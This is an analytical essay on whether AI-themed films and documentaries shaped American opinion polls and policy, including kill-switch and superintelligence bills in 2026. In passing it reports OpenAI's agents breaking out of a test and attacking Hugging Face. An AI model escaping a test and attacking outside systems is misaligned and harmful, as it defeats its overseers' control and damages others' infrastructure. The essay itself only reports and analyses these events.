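In a 2018 experiment, which they described on the website Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition. They also asked people which science-fiction films they had seen, putting this question before the weapons questions for half the sample and after them for the other half. The order made no difference overall. People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first. But people weren't randomly assigned to watch the films, so something else about science-fiction fans may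 explain their views. When people gave reasons for their opposition, few mentioned films.

In an early experiment on framing AI, Obozintsev combined a positive message with a "Pandora's box" warning, a metaphor that documentaries often repeat. She found that the combination produced stronger positive emotions but had no other discernible effect on opinions.

A larger survey, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), asked 1,222 Americans about fiction directly in the spring of 2020. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. Those who found entertainment's portrayal of AI realistic were slightly more likely to think a takeover possible than those who didn't (24 percent against 19 percent), but less likely to think AI could replace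 jobs (54 percent against 69 percent).

Nader and colleagues measured these beliefs at the same time, so their study can't show which came first. Someone who already expects robots to rebel may find *The Terminator* more realistic.

### Opinion polls, 2020 to 2026

The survey by Nader and colleagues also provides a baseline for public opinion before ChatGPT. In 2020, 49 percent of respondents were optimistic about the future of AI and 20 percent were pessimistic. By September 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. The questions differ, but the change is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

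Fear of extinction is harder to track. Reports of three polls give tempting figures:

- In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
- In mid-September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the figure in its title.
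- Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures rise in steps of ten points, but the questions differed. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely, so Quinnipiac's question should produce a higher figure than YouGov's even if opinion hasn't changed. Answers also varied by question within the October 2025 survey, in which 63 percent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, ten points more than thought it would destroy humanity.

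Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. If frightening films raised concern in general, it should have risen in both groups, unless mostly liberals watched the films or found them convincing. Engagious did find that worried executives persuaded liberals more than conservatives. The Trump administration's support for faster AI development may also explain the difference, and is probably a stronger reason, since people who never watch documentaries hear about it too.

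Fear also hasn't stopped people from using the technology. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### September 2026 and The AI Doc

*The AI Doc* was on Netflix by 15 September 2026, and polls published over the next two weeks showed that many Americans were worried about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll on 18 September in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. Four days later, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39 percent saw AI's effect on society as negative, up from 36 percent in August. A campaigner could easily present the film and the polls together.

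The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may not be real. The poll had a margin of error of three points, and the margin on the difference between two such polls is about four. Even if the rise is real, too much else had happened to isolate its cause. News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had spread widely. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. The public was also still learning about the attack on Hugging Face. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

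To match that, the film would have had to change the answers of three percent of American adults, or about 8 million people. If one viewer in ten changed their answer, 80 million adults would have had to watch it in the few days between its arrival on Netflix and the end of the poll on 20 September. Netflix counted 38 million households worldwide that watched *The Social Dilemma* in four weeks.

Even a survey that asked people whether they had watched *The AI Doc* wouldn't show whether the film had worried them, because their worry could just as easily have led them to it. Somebody frightened by Coxon's resignation on Tuesday, for example, might look for a documentary about it a week later.

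Quinnipiac asked its question about daily harm and good at the end of March 2026, days after the film opened in cinemas, and again at the end of September. The answers hardly changed, but that doesn't prove that the film failed. They hardly changed after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation either, so the question may be a poor measure of fear about the distant future.

Netflix could run a better test by recommending the film to a random half of a large group of subscribers and later surveying both halves, including people who never watched. News such as Coxon's resignation would reach both halves equally. But most people ignore recommendations. If the recommendation led only one extra subscriber in 20 to watch, an effect of 0.14 standard deviations among viewers would shrink to 0.007 when averaged over everyone who got the recommendation, and researchers would need survey answers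 from about 320,000 people in each half to detect it. Paying 1,600 people to watch one film or the other would be much easier.

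## What is known about the effect on policymakers

Researchers can pay 2,000 people to watch a film and question them five days later, but they can rarely do this with policymakers. Policymakers do leave records that ordinary viewers don't, such as diaries, letters, hearing transcripts and dated votes. Researchers can occasionally use these to trace a film's influence on one decision.

### Mentions, screenings and decisions

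A transcript can show that a lawmaker mentioned a film or television show, but a mention alone is not evidence that it shaped the lawmaker's views on policy. In April 2026, for example, Representative Eric Burlison told a House roundtable on AI that one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

Showing that a film was screened for lawmakers takes evidence such as a guest list, because a screening near the Capitol may have no legislators in the audience. Showing that a film changed an official's decision is much harder. It takes a record of what the official intended beforehand, a new step after the viewing, and some reason to think that other causes wouldn't have led to the same step.

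The best example of a film's effect on policymakers comes from 1983, when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a few days later whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Each step can be dated, and the film prompted Reagan's question. But officials had worried about the problem for years, so the answer and the policy came from them.

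Later that year Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. He wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. He was already building up the deterrent, so a film can frighten a president and leave him more committed to his existing policy.

### Slaughterbots in Geneva

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a fictional film of less than eight minutes, made by the Future of Life Institute with Stuart Russell. An executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell says that the component technologies already exist and that time to act is short.

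Campaigners showed the short film *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in November 2017, at an event alongside United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats working on the subject were in the building that week, so some of them probably saw it. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined Human Rights Watch's list of states that wanted a ban, bringing the total to 22.

The timing makes the film look more effective than it probably was. Brazil and Iraq declared their positions on the opening day, and diplomats normally clear such statements with their governments before they travel. Countries had been joining the list at these meetings since 2014, and five joined at a single conference in December 2016. That conference also set up the 2017 talks, so the film can't have caused them.

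*Slaughterbots* prompted debate about autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce drones for killing civilians, would have no defence against them and couldn't keep them from terrorists. Stuart Russell and others published a reply. The states in the UN talks on these weapons adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but hadn't agreed a treaty by the end of 2025. The talks run by consensus, so one delegation could block a treaty even if the film had persuaded most of the others.

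### City bans and Coded Bias

The campaign against facial recognition that Shalini Kantayya filmed for *Coded Bias* had won over lawmakers before the documentary premiered in January 2020. The first bans came in 2019, when San Francisco stopped its police and other departments from using the technology in May, and Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year. Joy Buolamwini's testimony to a House committee, which the film builds towards, also took place in May 2019. At that hearing Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, agreed with Democrats that the technology needed a time-out.

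The film's effect on later measures is harder to judge. Boston's council voted for a ban in June 2020, five months after the premiere, but the film didn't go on general release until that November. George Floyd had died under a policeman's knee in Minneapolis a month before the vote. On the day of the vote, the New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match. The next day Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies using the technology, but it did not pass.

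King County, which includes Seattle, and the state of Maine acted in the months after PBS broadcast the film in March 2021. These are the best places to look for an effect, because councillors and legislators could easily have seen it by then. Meeting minutes in which one of them cited the film would show only that it was mentioned. Showing that it affected the result would require finding a member who had been undecided or opposed beforehand. This would be hard to show because both places could have copied the bans in other cities.

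### What The Social Dilemma's campaign claims

Tristan Harris told Liedtke and Myers, of the Associated Press, that he hoped *The Social Dilemma* would wake people up as Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had led to seat-belt laws. Nader's book is a good model because its influence is unusually well documented. It came out in 1965, Nader testified to the Senate, and General Motors had to apologise at a hearing for having private detectives investigate him. Congress passed a car-safety law in 1966. But the law also owed a lot to the scandal and to the tens of thousands of Americans dying on the roads each year.

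The Social Dilemma's *Impact Highlights* is the film campaign's own account of what it achieved between September 2020 and January 2021. In it, an executive of Harris's Center for Humane Technology says that millions now share its mission, including "high-profile global leaders", but names none of them. The campaign claims more specifically that the film contributed to a drive that gathered an estimated 800,000 signatures before the American election. The next sentence says that Facebook paused its recommendations of political groups on 30 October and later made the pause permanent.

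Placing these sentences together encourages readers to connect them, but Facebook had other reasons to act. The election was days away, and the company had known for years that its recommendations were steering people into extremist groups. Mark Zuckerberg had already told senators about the pause on 28 October. It became permanent after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, which put far more pressure on Facebook than a petition could. Facebook also made the decision itself, without any law requiring it.

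The most believable claim in The Social Dilemma's report is the modest one that the film helped the Center reach new audiences and "unlock new funding". With more money, the Center could hire people to talk to legislators. That could be the film's largest effect on policy, but records of who watched it would barely show it.

Lawmakers were already treating Harris as an expert before the film came out. In *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, his written testimony for a 2019 Senate hearing, he said he had failed to change Google from inside and that only outside pressure, including from policymakers and the media, could work. He testified to a House subcommittee in January 2020, weeks before the premiere, and to a Senate one in April 2021. The film gave lawmakers something to refer to, and Senator Lindsey Graham brought it up when he questioned the heads of Facebook and Twitter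 in November 2020.

The end of *The Social Dilemma* named no law for viewers to support, but the campaign's *Take Action* page later asked people to track the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022. The bill would have stopped most targeting of adverts by personal data, but Congress didn't pass it. The film may have influenced the child-safety bills of that period, but so may Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked the company's research on teenagers in 2021 and testified about it. Senators could quote those documents when questioning executives, which they couldn't do with the film's dramatised scenes.

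### Biden and Mission: Impossible

The most repeated story about a film and AI policy involves the action film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Joe Biden watched it at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI, the Associated Press published an interview in which Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

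Reed was in the room when Biden watched the film, so there is good evidence that he saw it. But Reed's remark assumes that Biden was already worried about AI, and the dates support this. The film opened on 12 July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced safety promises from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. In the same interview, Reed described Biden seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Both demonstrations showed what AI could do at the time, and a president had obvious reasons to care about someone faking his voice.

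The order's description of dangerous models does sound like the Entity, since it includes models that could evade human control through deception. The order also made companies report safety tests on their most powerful models. But Biden could have heard such concerns elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement on extinction risk that May, and Biden had met AI executives the same month. In June he met outside experts in San Francisco, including Harris and Buolamwini, who had both been central figures in documentaries and could now speak to him directly.

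Reed's story probably spread because it made a technical order easy to picture. It is good evidence that a president saw a film and reacted to it, but it does little to show that the order would have differed if he had chosen a different film.

### The AI Doc in Washington

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc* ends by asking viewers to contact Congress, so its makers had an interest in reaching legislators. On the night it opened, 27 March 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington campaign group, showed it at a cinema in Georgetown. The group's event listing, *Screening of THE AI DOC*, gives a casual dress code and doesn't describe the event as one for members of Congress. Some congressional staff may well have gone, since the screening was in Washington.

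Two months later, in *The One Movie You Have to See*, Siskind and Gormely (2026) told congressional staff that they needed to watch the film. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group that favours a hard line against America's adversaries, and wrote the article for The National Interest, a foreign-policy magazine. They praised the film for covering the whole debate and argued that Congress couldn't stay passive. The film also led them to ask whether America could keep the most powerful models in its own hands. Roher, however, ends the film by calling for an international treaty. A staff member who followed the article's advice could therefore come away wanting Congress to act, but in a quite different way from what Roher recommends.

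Lawmakers were alarmed about AI that spring. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes the roundtable where Burlison mentioned *Star Trek*, held three weeks after the film opened. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, feared that Congress would do nothing for ten years and then find the house on fire. Both remarks would fit in Roher's film, but the article mentions no documentary and attributes much of the anxiety to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release.

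Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who is also prominent in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Sanders was helping to spread the warning, so this example doesn't show how films affect politicians. Ladish told the newspaper that he left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers, then decided the field had plenty of research and needed people who could explain it.

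### The charge of coordination

Netflix released *The AI Doc* on 15 September 2026. The next day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance a bill that would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. *What Are the Odds?* (Becker, 2026), on the conservative website RedState, put the two events in one headline and said the film took three years to make. The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) reported that people on social media were also suspicious of the timing, and that some called the film propaganda. The article mentioned money from the Open Society and Ford foundations, but gave no amounts and didn't connect either foundation to Kennedy or to Netflix's choice of date.

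The calendar for the year helps to judge how odd the timing was.

| 2026 | Films | Events and politics |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas | |
| 16 April | | House roundtable on AI |
| July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; a House kill-switch bill follows on the 23rd |
| 8 September | | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 15 September | *The AI Doc* reaches Netflix | Two senators press for a vote on testing AI models |
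| 16 September | | Kennedy's request fails; date set for Sanders's private briefing |
| 23 September | | Sanders and Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 12 October | Netflix premieres *AI Gone Wild* | |

Congress was so busy with AI that September that a film released on almost any day in the middle two weeks of the month would have come out close to some bill, letter or briefing. The film also took three years to make, which counts against the charge that its timing was deliberate. Nobody in 2023 could have planned it around a Senate request that came after a hacking incident in July 2026 and eight days after a resignation. The film had also been available elsewhere since March.

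Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on the AI "kill switch" bill, a procedure that any one senator can block. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that doctors might have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

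Advocacy groups did coordinate openly, in more ordinary ways. On the day of the Netflix release, the Center for Humane Technology asked its readers to share the film with five people, host screenings and help create "massive public pressure" to change law and culture. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had shown the film in March, praised the House kill-switch bill in July. As Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported, the Future of Life Institute had given money to Harris's Center. These groups know one another and want similar laws, and viewers deserve to know that. Supporting Becker's insinuation would take more evidence, such as messages between Netflix and a Senate office, or proof that one of them moved a date to suit the other.

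### Incidents and insiders

The cause of the 2026 bills is better documented. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced theirs days after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. *The AI Doc* had been out for nearly four months by then, which suggests the film alone was not enough to produce the bill.

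Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal argued in a September letter, obtained by Axios, that hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm the agents could do. They had introduced their bill in September 2025, before both the hacking and the premiere of *The AI Doc*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI staff with reviving older proposals and prompting several new ones within a week.

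A letter like this records the reason that senators chose to give, and they have a motive to leave films out because a cyberattack sounds like a more serious reason than a documentary. Stories like Reed's have the opposite bias, since an aide may enjoy telling reporters that the president watches Tom Cruise. The timing of the bills is therefore better evidence than anyone's explanation of them, and it suggests that the incidents had more influence than the films.

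Netflix's *AI Gone Wild* is an example of events influencing a film rather than the reverse. According to Pozirekides, the 27-minute programme belongs to a series designed to follow the news quickly, and Congress already had bills on the subject when it appeared.

### Briefings and lobbying

Several people who warn viewers in documentaries also warn politicians in private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had invited senators of both parties to hear Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra on 16 September. Hinton is the subject of Nick Holt's film, Tegmark spoke in Chris Paine's, and Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, is in *The AI Doc*. A week later, PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported on the bill that he and Representative Greg Casar had written.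 If that bill contained Cotra's arguments, a reader couldn't tell whether they came from the film or from Cotra directly.

Briefings have advantages over films because senators can ask questions and the expert can discuss a particular clause in a bill. But briefings don't guarantee laws either. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held a series of private forums with experts and executives, including Harris and Elon Musk. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, praised the discussions as productive, but the Senate passed no comprehensive AI law as a result.

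The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy donors worried about extinction spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, which placed sympathetic people in universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Future of Life Institute's newer fund for online videos and similar work planned to spend $100,000 a month. Even if the donors spent only $200 million, that is about $20 million a year, more than sixteen times the fund's planned spending. Spending doesn't measure influence, but an official who worries about AI in 2026 is more likely to have worked with someone from the donors' network than to have been persuaded by a film.

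Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump support political funds that promote the opposite message. These funds call people worried about AI "doomers" and accuse them of helping Anthropic through regulation. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights, the subject of *Coded Bias*.

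That September, neither films nor incidents swayed the two most influential policymakers, House speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump. Johnson said Congress shouldn't smother American innovation, and Solender reported that he planned no action before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### Asking officials, and their voters

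Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two rounds, and many officials of both parties felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. The shift could reflect ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed it, or any film released in the same year, and the survey can't separate their effects. Officials could be asked where their opinions of AI come from, though they may not know.

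On the more general question of what influences lawmakers, 94 percent of congressional staff said in surveys the Congressional Management Foundation published in 2017 that a visit from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker. Staff have an incentive to say this, since they would not want to tell a pollster that voters don't matter. Still, Dave Min also pointed to constituents at the April roundtable, when he warned that people in members' districts would soon feel the effects of AI and that Congress might face "a revolution".

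If constituents matter that much, a documentary is most likely to influence Congress through viewers who call their representatives. The workshop film that researchers tested in 2022 made people more likely to sign up for a newsletter, which is a smaller step than *The AI Doc* asked viewers to take. The makers of *The AI Doc* could publish how many people scanned the code at the end, and congressional offices could compare that with their own records of calls about AI.

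A campaign group could run a stricter test by paying for free screenings in a random half of the 435 House districts and comparing how many members from each half later co-sponsored a bill. The House is too small for this test to detect modest effects. If 20 percent of members would have co-sponsored anyway, the screenings would have to raise that to about 32 percent, or some 26 extra members in the half with screenings, before researchers could reliably distinguish the effect from chance. The test would probably miss the effect of a film that won over five members, although five votes can decide a bill.
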